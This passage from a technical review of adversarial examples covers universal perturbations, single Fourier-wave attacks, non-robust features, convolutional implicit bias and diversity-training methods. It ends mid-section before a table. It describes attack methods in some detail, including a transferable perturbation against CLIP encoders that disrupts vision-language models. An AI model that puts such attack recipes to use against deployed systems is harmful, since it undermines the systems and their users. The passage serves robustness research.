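A random vector of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10 per cent of images, while the universal perturbation fooled it on 85 per cent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that a random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network on most images. They suspected that the universal perturbation works because the boundaries near different images face in similar directions.

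To test this, they found the shortest adversarial perturbation for each of many images. Such a perturbation is perpendicular to the nearby boundary. They scaled each one to unit length, made them the columns of a matrix, and computed its singular vectors. These are perpendicular directions ranked by how much of the columns' total squared length they account for. This share fell quickly through the ranking, whereas it would have declined slowly if the boundaries faced in unrelated directions. A small set of directions therefore accounted for most of the boundaries. A random vector of length 2,000 built from the top 100 directions fooled the network on 38 per cent of a separate set of images, nearly four times as many as an unrestricted random vector.

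This calculation closely resembles the one for NADs, but it uses directions perpendicular to the boundary instead of gradients. G averages over many untrained networks, while this matrix combines many images for one trained network. The matrix therefore shows that many images share the same sensitive directions, but not that the network's output already changed steeply along them before training.

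The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a related method that builds universal perturbations from directions that a network's layer amplifies. It finds these directions from the singular vectors of the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the image. The layer amplifies the top singular vector most. The method needed only a few images to fool networks at relatively high rates.

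The same network can have many universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five nearly perpendicular ones for GoogLeNet by processing the images in different orders. Perturbations also transfer between architectures, though less well than between images. The one computed for VGG-19 fooled every other network they tested on more than 53 per cent of images. Fine-tuning the VGG-F network on perturbed images reduced the success rate of new universal perturbations from 93.7 to 76.2 per cent, but repeating the process brought no further improvement.

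### Single waves

If sensitive directions are common to many images, they may also have a simple form. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, argue that in CNNs they are close to single Fourier waves. If the image wraps around at its edges and there is no non-linear activation, a convolutional layer changes only a wave's strength and position. They prove that a stack of these layers amplifies some single wave at least as much as any other input, though the wave's strength may differ between the three colour channels. The result also holds with normalisation layers and skip connections.

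If a layer keeps only every s-th position, the input it amplifies most can be a mixture of the few frequencies that aliasing merges. This fits the earlier suggestion that aliasing contributes to the comb-like spectra of ResNet-18's NADs.

The theory does not determine which wave a network will be most sensitive to, since that depends on its weights. A CNN without pooling can be most sensitive to waves even though its architecture favours none of them. The steepest wave varies between random networks, and averaging over all the networks gives a flat G. A trained CNN's sensitivity to some wave therefore does not by itself show that its architecture preferred that wave.

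#### Testing the waves

Tsuzuku and Sato's attack adds one wave to every image. The attacker chooses only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical frequencies, and needs to see only the network's predicted labels. On CIFAR-10, Tsuzuku and Sato limited the change in each pixel value to 10/255 of its range. Across four CNNs, the most effective wave for each network changed 50.7 to 82.3 per cent of its predictions, while random noise changed 5.0 to 8.1 per cent.

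Adding the largest possible value to a single pixel changed almost no predictions, although the two changes are similar in length. With pixel values from 0 to 1, such a wave typically has a length of about 1.5, and a change to one pixel in all three colour channels has a length of at most 1.7. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its length.

For ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used one wave for all four networks. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed with the same limit of 10/255.

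| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| One wave for all networks | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Best universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for each network | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |

The single wave was less effective than the best universal perturbations, but it needed no gradients and no optimisation over thousands of pixels. Doubling the limit raised its success rate to between 62.3 and 76.3 per cent.

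An MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units mostly lacked such sensitive frequencies, which agrees with the earlier finding that G does not rank directions for an MLP. But architecture cannot be the only influence, because the same CNN designs behaved differently on different datasets. On CIFAR-100, 83.4 per cent of LeNet's predictions changed, compared with only 0.4 per cent on MNIST, even though the limit for MNIST was three times as high.

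#### Which frequencies are the most harmful?

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, mapped sensitivity by adding one wave at a time and recording the error rate for each. Every wave had an L2 norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these waves change a typical pixel by about 0.13 and 0.07 respectively, so they were stronger than those Tsuzuku and Sato used.

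Networks trained in the ordinary way on either dataset were very sensitive to waves of all but the lowest frequencies. Some waves raised the error rate on ImageNet above 90 per cent without hiding what the image showed.

This may be consistent with the small low-frequency margins that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured on ImageNet, because the ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues covers only waves with up to 31 cycles across the image in each direction. An image 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112 cycles, so the edge of the map is still well below the highest frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato also found that ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones.

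The methods also differ. Yin and colleagues added a fixed wave with a random sign, whereas DeepFool searches a group of frequencies for the best combination for each image. A network could tolerate most very broad waves but still have a nearby decision boundary that a chosen combination of them would reach.

Researchers also disagree about whether adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. Yin and colleagues found that perturbations of ordinarily trained networks tend to be high-frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato tested a method that takes one step in the direction of the gradient's signs, and found that its perturbations were concentrated at the frequencies the network was sensitive to. These frequencies varied with the dataset and architecture and were not always high. We would expect this result from the first-order argument, because the perturbation and the network's sensitivity depend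 on the same gradient.

### Recent vision models

Many current vision systems use transformers instead of CNNs. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier work arguing that attention, which combines information from different image patches, increasingly weakens high frequencies with depth. This would make transformers less sensitive to fine patterns, but it does not make them uniformly robust. *FastDINOv2* (2025) used Yin and colleagues' method to map the errors of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. A training curriculum based on image frequency made the model considerably more robust to some low-to-middle frequencies but more vulnerable to some middle-to-high ones.

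Ordinary image damage also has a direction. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) studies vision-language models, which process images and text together. It describes each kind of damage by the frequencies it changes. Motion blur mainly affects high frequencies, JPEG compression affects middle ones, and a brightness change affects frequency zero. It then measures how much these frequencies overlap with those the model's attention emphasises for a given text prompt.

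The first-order argument gives a reason to expect such an overlap to matter. Let λₖ be the mean squared slope along direction k, and pₖ the mean squared size of the perturbation in that direction. If the perturbation is independent of the gradient and its components are uncorrelated, the mean squared change in the output is approximately

Σ λₖ·pₖ.

If the slopes along two directions are the eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, the same amount of damage affects this measure 100 times as much along the steeper direction. However, a model is not necessarily most sensitive to the frequencies its attention emphasises, because attention is not the same as slope.

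Universal perturbations also work on recent models. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a method that trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings (lists of numbers). Many vision-language models use a CLIP image encoder to process pictures, so a weakness in the encoder can affect all of them.

The attack looks for one perturbation that makes an image's embedding as different as possible from the original. It uses a pool of 16, 32 or 64 encoders, including ResNets and vision transformers. At each step it selects a few encoders, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least and those rarely selected so far. It then adjusts the perturbation to work better on them, keeping every change in a pixel value within 12/255.

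Huang and colleagues report that a single perturbation worked on new images, on other datasets and on encoders outside the pool used to produce it. It also disrupted captioning and question answering in large vision-language models. Larger pools produced perturbations that transferred better.

To a first approximation, a perturbation can transfer across many different encoders only if those encoders amplify it. Recent encoders therefore seem to share some sensitive directions, even when their architectures differ. NADs do not obviously explain this overlap, because the leading NADs of the CNNs in the original study differed greatly between architectures. Similar training data or objectives could also give different encoders the same weaknesses.

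In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues warn that attackers might use NADs to design stronger perturbations, but they did not test this. A test could limit an attack on a trained network to its first 100 NADs and compare the result with attacks limited to its last 100 NADs or to 100 low-frequency waves. If the attack succeeded with much smaller perturbations in the first 100 NADs than in either alternative, this would link the preferences of an untrained architecture to the weaknesses of a trained network on photographs.

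## Is the vulnerability due to architecture, data or training?

Architecture, data and training all contribute to the vulnerability. Datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. Architecture influences which of these patterns a network uses, and training can produce a fragile solution even when a robust one exists. The evidence from photographs is strongest for the role of the data.

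### Features that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations change real predictive features of the dataset. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each input, within a set limit, to make y·f(x) as small as possible.

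In D(v), for example, the feature vᵀx/ε equals y, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can move each input a distance r reduces this to 1 − r/ε. If r = 0.5, the usefulness falls to 0.5 when ε = 1 and to −4 when ε = 0.1. The feature predicts every label for both values of ε, but it is robust to this attack only when ε = 1.

Sometimes the most accurate classifier has to use a fragile feature. Ilyas and colleagues analyse two normally distributed classes. If the features vary independently, the best linear weight for each feature is its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one feature has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best weights are then 1 and 40. A classifier that uses only the first feature is 84.1 per cent accurate, and its boundary is 1 away from the centre of each class. Using both features raises accuracy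 to 98.7 per cent but reduces that distance to 0.125.

This is a structural failure, because any classifier with the best possible accuracy must be fragile. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but standard training still produces a fragile one. The fragility in that case depends on inductive bias as well as the data.

### The relabelling experiment

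To test whether real datasets contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which only the perturbations could teach a network the right answer:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Change the image slightly so that the network predicts the target class.
4. Label the changed image with the target class.
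5. Train a new network on these images and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Random target classes | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Target class determined by the true class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

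Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. With random targets, a little of the accuracy may come from traces of visible features in the perturbations. The last row shows that this can't be the full explanation. If every cat is labelled "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will get ordinary cats wrong. The network can only have learned the correct classes from the perturbations.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on perturbed images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This suggests that architectures differ in how readily they use the same non-robust features.

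#### Perturbations that teach nothing

In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial perturbations contain no such features. His attack changes an image so that one network predicts the target class, while networks trained the same way from different seeds still predict the original class.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on ordinary adversarial examples gave 62.0 per cent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 per cent with fixed targets. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the figures were 11.3 and 7.8 per cent, about chance. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and their experiment does not measure how common those causes are.

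Crawford and colleagues estimated this by testing a perturbation on four networks trained from other seeds. They measured how far it moves the networks' average prediction and divided this by the typical distance between predictions for ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes features the networks share, while a score near 0 means it exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

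On CIFAR-10, 39.6 per cent of successful attacks scored below 0.1 when each pixel value could change by up to 3/255 of its range. That share fell to 14.5 per cent at 5/255 and 0.2 per cent at 8/255. Bugs therefore matter mostly when perturbations are very small, and larger perturbations nearly always change shared features.

The measure assumes that networks from different seeds learn similar features. If only one seed in five learns a useful feature, an attack on that feature will look like a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when training runs vary a lot, as they do in an underspecified pipeline.

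#### Training on robust features

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features. They started with a network trained adversarially, meaning on inputs perturbed to raise the loss. They then built new images that produced the same activity in that network's last hidden layer as the originals. An ordinary network trained on these images was substantially more robust than one trained on the originals.

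In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network had 42.2 per cent accuracy under attack at 3/255, compared with 3.7 per cent for a network trained on ordinary images. But at 8/255 it scored only 2.0 per cent, while the adversarially trained network scored 61.6 per cent.

Crawford and colleagues say that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) treats this gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a network robust. They disagree, because most successful attacks at 8/255 changed features that the other networks shared, and they conclude that the network had relearned non-robust features from the supposedly robust images. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate because some non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the patterns behind robust ones.

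### Moving and removing frequencies

If the vulnerability is due to the data, moving the useful information to other directions should also move the nearby decision boundaries. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight!* by swapping the low and high frequencies of every image and training new networks on the swapped images. The swap preserves all distances between images.

For MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins mostly moved from low frequencies to high ones. The effect was unclear for CIFAR-10, where the margins were already fairly even. The researchers conclude that the margins depend on the data, not just the architecture.

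However, the new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones. An architecture with no preferred directions should produce an exact mirror image, apart from random differences between runs, because the swap only rotates or reflects the input space. We would therefore expect this mismatch if architecture also mattered. The experiment changes the data while keeping the architecture fixed, so although it can show that the data matter, it cannot rule out an effect of architecture.

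Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also removed high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only the lowest 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 cosine waves. A DenseNet-121 trained on these images became insensitive to high frequencies and scored 89.67 per cent on the original test images, about 3 points less than a network trained on the originals. But the network trained on the originals scored 27.45 per cent when tested on filtered images. It depended on high frequencies, even though a network could be almost as accurate without them.

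Filtering also worked on a network that had already learned to use high frequencies. After a few more epochs of training on the filtered images, the network lost its sensitivity to those frequencies and scored 90.79 per cent on the original test set.

This would not happen in a linear classifier trained by plain gradient descent. If the training images contain no high frequencies, the gradient for the high-frequency weights is zero, so they keep their old values. In a CNN, the same filters process all frequencies, so further training on low frequencies can also change the response to high ones. The result may therefore depend partly on the architecture, even though the researchers changed only the data.

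### How convolution affects the perturbations

The opposite experiment keeps the data fixed and changes the architecture. Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024) did this in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* to find out why perturbations of CNNs often contain high frequencies.

The argument starts from a theory by Gunasekar and colleagues about linear networks with L layers. Many such networks can fit the same data. Training a fully connected one leads to the solution whose overall weights have the smallest squared length. Training a convolutional one with filters as wide as the image leads to a solution that minimises a different quantity, which favours using only a few frequencies.

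Suppose two waves each determine the label, as in the earlier predictor a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂. The fully connected network minimises a² + (1 − a)², so it uses both waves equally, with a = 0.5. A convolutional network with L = 4 minimises (√a + √(1 − a))², which is 2 at a = 0.5 but 1 at a = 0 or a = 1, so this network uses only one wave. Both networks are perfectly accurate, but the margin is 1.41 for the fully connected network and 1 for the convolutional one.

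Real CNNs use small filters, which cannot isolate a single frequency. In the earlier example with eight values, averaging two neighbours kept 15 per cent of the energy at frequency 3, whereas averaging all eight would keep only frequency 0. Caro and colleagues prove for linear networks that smaller filters shift the overall weights towards high frequencies.

Their experiments support this. In networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of high-frequency energy in the weights fell as the filters grew from 3 pixels wide to 32. Networks with small filters but separate weights at each position had a different frequency pattern from CNNs. The bias therefore depends on using small filters and on applying the same filter at every position.

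#### A hidden signal

The clearest test is in an earlier version of the work, *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020). Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues hid a faint signal for each class in one frequency band of the CIFAR-10 training and test images, so a network that found the signal would score higher. Without the signal, linear networks scored about 40 per cent. The table gives test accuracy for three-layer linear networks.

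| Architecture | Low-frequency signal | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100.0 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Convolutional, full-width filters | 100.0 | 39.8 | 41.0 |
| Small filters, separate weights at each position | 100.0 | 47.4 | 54.7 |
| Convolutional, small filters | 100.0 | 94.2 | 98.5 |

The signals in different bands had different strengths, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. In the last column, every network had the same useful information, but only the CNN with small filters used all of it.

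Caro and colleagues also compared larger networks trained on ImageNet. Perturbations for purely convolutional networks had the most high-frequency energy, while those for vision transformers had less, particularly when the transformer divided the image into large patches.

#### What architecture does not explain

Architecture affected the form of the perturbations much more than whether an attack succeeded. In the 2020 experiments, a standard attack fooled every type of network, including fully connected networks and vision transformers, on 99.7 to 100 per cent of test images. The attack was too strong to show which architectures were more robust, but it does show that all of them were vulnerable.

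The bias also depends on the data. On MNIST, which has little useful high-frequency information, the 2020 study found no difference between architectures in the perturbations' frequencies.

NADs do not capture this effect of small filters. For a CNN without pooling or skip connections, G does not rank directions, yet small filters made a CNN better at using the hidden high-frequency signal. NADs and the work on filters therefore describe different ways architecture influences feature choice.

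### How data and architecture combine

The frequency swap shows that the data determine which directions contain information about the label, and the D(v) experiments show that the architecture influences which of those directions the network uses.

The earlier linear model can show both together. In that model, each slope is proportional to the signal's size times its eigenvalue in G. Suppose the low-frequency signal has size 1, the high-frequency signal has size 0.1, and the swap exchanges them. The table gives the distance to the boundary along each direction for a network that fits the labels exactly.

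| Architecture | Images | Low-frequency margin | High-frequency margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Original | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| No preference | Swapped | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| Low-frequency eigenvalue twice as large | Original | 1.0 | 20.1 |
| Low-frequency eigenvalue twice as large | Swapped | 5.1 | 1.0 |

Without a preference, the margins swap exactly. With a preference for low frequencies, the smaller margin still follows the larger signal, but the other margin falls from 20.1 to 5.1. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found a similarly imperfect mirror image on MNIST and ImageNet, but they did not test whether those networks' NADs account for it.

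A much stronger preference could override the data. If the low-frequency eigenvalue were 100 times as large, the boundary would stay closer along the low-frequency direction even after the swap. Similarly, CNNs have ignored a perfect linear signal in an extra channel because it lay in an unfavoured direction.

### When training prefers a fragile solution

Fully connected networks are vulnerable too, although G gives them no preferred directions. In another experiment from *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained an MLP on data with two features, each of which was enough to classify every example correctly. The first feature was ε or −ε, depending on the class. Along the second, the classes alternated every 10 units, so a boundary with several pieces could stay 5 units away from every example.

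When ε was below 0.2, the MLP used the alternating feature and almost ignored the other. Above 0.5, it suddenly switched to the simple feature, even though that brought the boundary much closer, to a distance of at most about 1 when ε = 1. Changing the seed made no difference. The researchers suggest that training tends to keep examples of the same class in one connected region, and can do so with the simple feature once ε is large enough.

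#### Small weights can mean small margins

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that training can lead to a fragile network when a robust one exists. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, under these assumptions:

- all m training inputs have length √d, where d is the number of input values;
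- the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two inputs;
- each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples;
- training uses the logistic or exponential loss and infinitely small steps, and reaches a low enough loss to classify every training example correctly.

The argument relies on earlier results about such training. As training continues, the weights keep growing, but their relative sizes approach a solution to the conditions for an optimum of this problem: find the smallest weights for which y·f(x) is at least 1 on every training example. These conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. In a linear classifier, the smallest weights give the largest distance to the boundary. Vardi and colleagues prove that this is no longer true with a hidden layer, because every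 network that meets the conditions is fragile.

For example, take 2,500 perpendicular inputs with 10,000 values each, half of them in each class. Each input has length 100. Two different networks can give exactly the right output, +1 or −1, on every example:

- A robust network has a separate hidden unit for each example, and each unit responds only near its own example. Changing a prediction takes a perturbation longer than 25. Half the sum of the squared weights is about 2,500.
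- A fragile network has one hidden unit for all the positive examples and another for all the negative ones. A perturbation of length 2 brings the output to zero. Half the sum of the squared weights can be as low as 0.71.

Sharing units makes the weights much smaller, but it also lets one perturbation affect every example. In the theorem, the perturbation points along the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, and its length is at most of order √(d/m) when the classes are of comparable size. Adding it changes the prediction for every training example in one class, and subtracting it does the same for the other class.

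When the classes are of equal size, the class averages also differ in this direction, so the perturbation changes a feature that separates the training data. The training and data explanations therefore overlap. But the network relies on that feature instead of a robust alternative because of how it was trained.

The theorem applies only if there are fewer examples than values in each input, or if few examples lie exactly at the minimum output of 1. But in experiments by Vardi and colleagues, the same kind of perturbation changed almost all the labels in much larger datasets. Making the network wider did not change the size of perturbation needed.

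#### Accurate on new data but still fragile

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues concerns only training examples. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new examples and to training sets of any size above a minimum. They assume that the data form k round clusters, each with a single label, and that the cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other.

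With enough examples to cover the clusters, training the same kind of network leads to a solution that classifies new data accurately. But a perturbation much shorter than √d can change its predictions, even though changing another network's predictions would take a perturbation of order √d. The same perturbation works for many inputs and for any network this training produces, similar to the universal perturbations researchers have found in image classifiers.

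The assumptions are far from those of ordinary image classification. The number of clusters has to satisfy

k·(p + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10,

where p is the largest absolute dot product between two centres and σ is the standard deviation within a cluster. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values. With σ = 1, the condition fails even for one cluster. With perfectly perpendicular centres and σ as small as 1/√d, it allows at most nine clusters. The conclusion may still hold when the condition fails, but the theorem does not establish it.

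#### Changing the training method

Crawford and colleagues trained a deeper network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even after small changes to them. At a perturbation size of 3/255, the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1, and so looked like bugs, fell from 39.6 to 16.2 per cent, but accuracy under attack rose only from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent.

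Sharpness-aware training did not make the shared features more robust. Changing them took an average perturbation of length 0.38 with either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training can therefore reduce quirks of individual networks without changing how much they rely on fragile features.

### The missing link between NADs and adversarial perturbations

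None of these studies tests whether NADs computed before training predict the adversarial directions of networks trained on photographs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not test the NAD-based attacks they warned about. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with NADs, they measured accuracy, and they measured margins using cosine waves rather than NADs. Caro and colleagues describe perturbations by frequency and do not compare them with NADs.

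Earlier theory showed that random networks have small adversarial perturbations, but Vardi and colleagues caution that such results, like NADs, may not apply to trained networks.

Even if a network's perturbations lay mostly along its first NADs, the data could be the cause, because the useful information and the preferred directions may both be at low frequencies.

Comparing architectures could separate these explanations. Researchers could train ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, whose leading NADs differ, on the same greyscale photographs. They could then measure how much of the energy of each network's perturbations lies in the first 100 NADs of each architecture. A perturbation unrelated to the NADs would have about 10 per cent of its energy in those 100, since a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 directions. If architecture influences the perturbations, each network's perturbations should overlap more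 with its own NADs than with the other network's. If the overlaps depend only on the data, a network's own NADs should have no special advantage.

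## How can the choice of features be tested or changed?

An engineer who wants a network to use one feature rather than another can select among trained networks, train several networks that are required to differ from each other, change the architecture or the form of the input, or alter the training images. All of these methods need information that the original training set lacks, because several features fit that set equally well.

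### Selecting a network with stress tests

The simplest approach is to train several networks, keep those with good held-out accuracy, and choose among them with a stress test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing these tests for the specific application. For example, they changed the time stamps in hospital records, since a warning of kidney injury should not depend on when a nurse entered a result.

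Selecting the best of several trained networks gains more when their true accuracies differ more. For Jordan's ImageNet networks, the standard deviation of true accuracy on ObjectNet was 0.179 points. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so even a perfect selection test would gain only about 0.45 points. Selection would have gained much more among the BERT networks of McCoy and colleagues, the best of which scored 47 points above the mean on sentences that swap subject and object, but it could not have fixed their shared failure on passive sentences.

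The test data also have to resemble the data the model will be used on. In their 2022 work on underspecification, Teney and colleagues trained classifiers to detect tumours in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, and tested them on images from hospitals absent from the training data. The classifiers' accuracy on 1 per cent of the test hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on the rest. But the classifier that was most accurate on one unfamiliar hospital's images was usually not the most accurate on another's.

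Choosing between networks takes fewer labels if people label the images on which the candidates disagree most, as Lee and colleagues propose. With two classes, exactly one of two networks is right about each disagreement. If the better network is right about 80 per cent of them, labelling five randomly chosen disagreements and picking the network that is right more often identifies it 94 per cent of the time. Labelling 15 identifies it 99.6 per cent of the time. If the networks disagree on only a tenth of all images, people would have to label about 50 random images to find five disagreements.

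A stress test covers only the behaviours that someone thought to test. For example, the *FastDINOv2* (2025) training curriculum caused a new weakness at higher frequencies, which a test limited to lower frequencies would have missed.

### Making the input gradients differ

Selecting among trained networks can't find a feature that none of them uses, and training more networks with different seeds may not produce one that uses it. In a small task with three useful features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained networks all relied on a roughly equal mix of the three.

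Teney and colleagues instead train several networks together and penalise them for having similar input gradients. For two networks f₁ and f₂, and apart from constant factors, the loss on an input x is

L(f₁) + L(f₂) + λ₁·cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) + λ₂·(‖P∇f₁ − ∇f₁‖² + ‖P∇f₂ − ∇f₂‖²).

- L is the usual prediction loss, so both networks have to fit the labels.
- cos² is the squared cosine of the angle between the input gradients. It is 1 when they lie along the same line and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the perpendicular case, small random changes to x affect the two outputs independently.
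- P projects a gradient onto the directions in which natural images vary near x. These directions follow the data manifold, the small part of input space that natural images occupy. The last term penalises any part of a gradient that points off the manifold.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

In the earlier example where x₁ = x₂ = y, a predictor a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ has the gradient (a, 1 − a). If a must lie between 0 and 1, two such gradients are perpendicular only when one predictor uses x₁ alone and the other uses x₂ alone, so the penalty separates the two features. Without that limit on a, other pairs also work, such as (2, −1) and (1/3, 2/3). Perpendicular gradients guarantee that the predictors are different functions, but not that each predictor matches one feature a person would recognise.

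The manifold penalty prevents predictors from counting as different when they give the same outputs on real images. Suppose the images have a third pixel, x₃, that is always zero. Two predictors with gradients (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71) give the same output for every real image, even though their gradients are almost exactly perpendicular. Projecting each gradient onto the manifold sets its third component to zero, so each predictor incurs a penalty of about 0.5·λ₂ for depending on x₃. Teney and colleagues estimated the manifold from unlabelled images, using either principal component analysis or a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images.

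#### Results on collages and tissue images

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, all four pictures indicated the class. In each of the four test sets, only one did, so a network had to use that picture to beat chance (50 per cent). The table gives the average accuracy over the four test sets, using the best network for each.

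| Training method | Number of networks | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 62.5 |
| Gradient penalty only | 8 | 63.0 |
| Gradient penalty only | 1,024 | 71.9 |
| Gradient and manifold penalties | 8 | 76.2 |
| Both penalties, then fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8 |
| Training on the test conditions | – | 85.5 |

Networks trained in the standard way used only the handwritten digit. Spectral decoupling, which had brought back a neglected feature in the coloured digits, also scored 62.5 per cent. With the gradient penalty alone, each network depended on one or a few isolated pixels, which explains why even 1,024 networks found so little. The fine-tuning step removed the penalties and showed each network only the pixels it was most sensitive to.

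The networks in this test were fully connected, so the result doesn't show whether the method can overcome a CNN's preference for low-index NADs.

On Camelyon17, the researchers trained 12 linear classifiers on the features of a fixed, pre-trained network. The best scored 82.5 per cent at the test hospital, compared with 68.4 per cent for standard training. The pre-trained network had evidently extracted useful features that its own classifier did not use. The method would fail if the feature extractor were trained as well, because the extractor could copy one feature into several channels and each classifier could then use a different copy.

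These scores can be reached only if someone always picks the best network. Training produces the candidate networks, but choosing between them still requires labelled examples from the intended setting or an expert who can inspect which features each one uses.

### Making the predictions differ

Two other methods from 2022 compare predictions instead of gradients. Both need unlabelled images in which the competing features do not always occur together, such as photos of cows on sand as well as on grass.

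DivDis, a method by Lee and colleagues, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Each head must fit the labelled images, and a penalty reduces the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled images. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another on the unlabelled images relies on the same feature.

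D-BAT, short for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, does reward disagreement. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train one network normally and then a second that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first on unlabelled images. If the networks give a label the probabilities p and q, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

−log( p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q ).

When p and q are both 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. When p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, it falls to 0.20.

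Both methods did well on tasks where standard training does poorly. Lee and colleagues used bird photographs in which every training waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. DivDis reached 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for an ordinary pair of networks and 33.4 per cent for their own version of an earlier gradient method by Teney and others. On digits whose colour matched the label only in training, D-BAT raised accuracy from 12.3 to 90.2 per cent.

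On Camelyon17, D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent using unlabelled images from the test hospital, or to 88.8 per cent using images from another hospital. DivDis scored 90.4 per cent with unlabelled images from another hospital. Teney and colleagues reported 82.5 per cent, but this is not directly comparable because they kept the feature extractor fixed and started from a weaker baseline.

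#### When disagreement picks the wrong feature

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) showed that both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. Suppose the wanted feature is x₁, but a first network has learned x₂, which always agrees with x₁ in training.

If x₁ and x₂ always conflict in the unlabelled data, D-BAT works well, because a network that uses x₁ disagrees with the first network everywhere. DivDis rejects that network, because its predictions can be worked out exactly from the first network's. If x₁ and x₂ are unrelated in the unlabelled data, DivDis accepts the network that uses x₁, but D-BAT penalises it for agreeing with the first network on half the inputs. On images that join a digit to a vehicle, unlabelled data unsuited to the method reduced accuracy by up to 30 points.

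Pagliardini and colleagues describe another failure, in which the second network keeps using the same feature and only reverses its answer on the unlabelled images. This can happen if those images are easy to tell apart from the training images.

The outcome of these methods still depends on the architecture. Benoit and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and found two other rules for labelling the images, one that an MLP learns readily and one that a ResNet-18 learns readily. They kept only training images on which both rules agreed with the true labels. They then ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images. In each set, the true labels always contradicted one rule and were unrelated to the other. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

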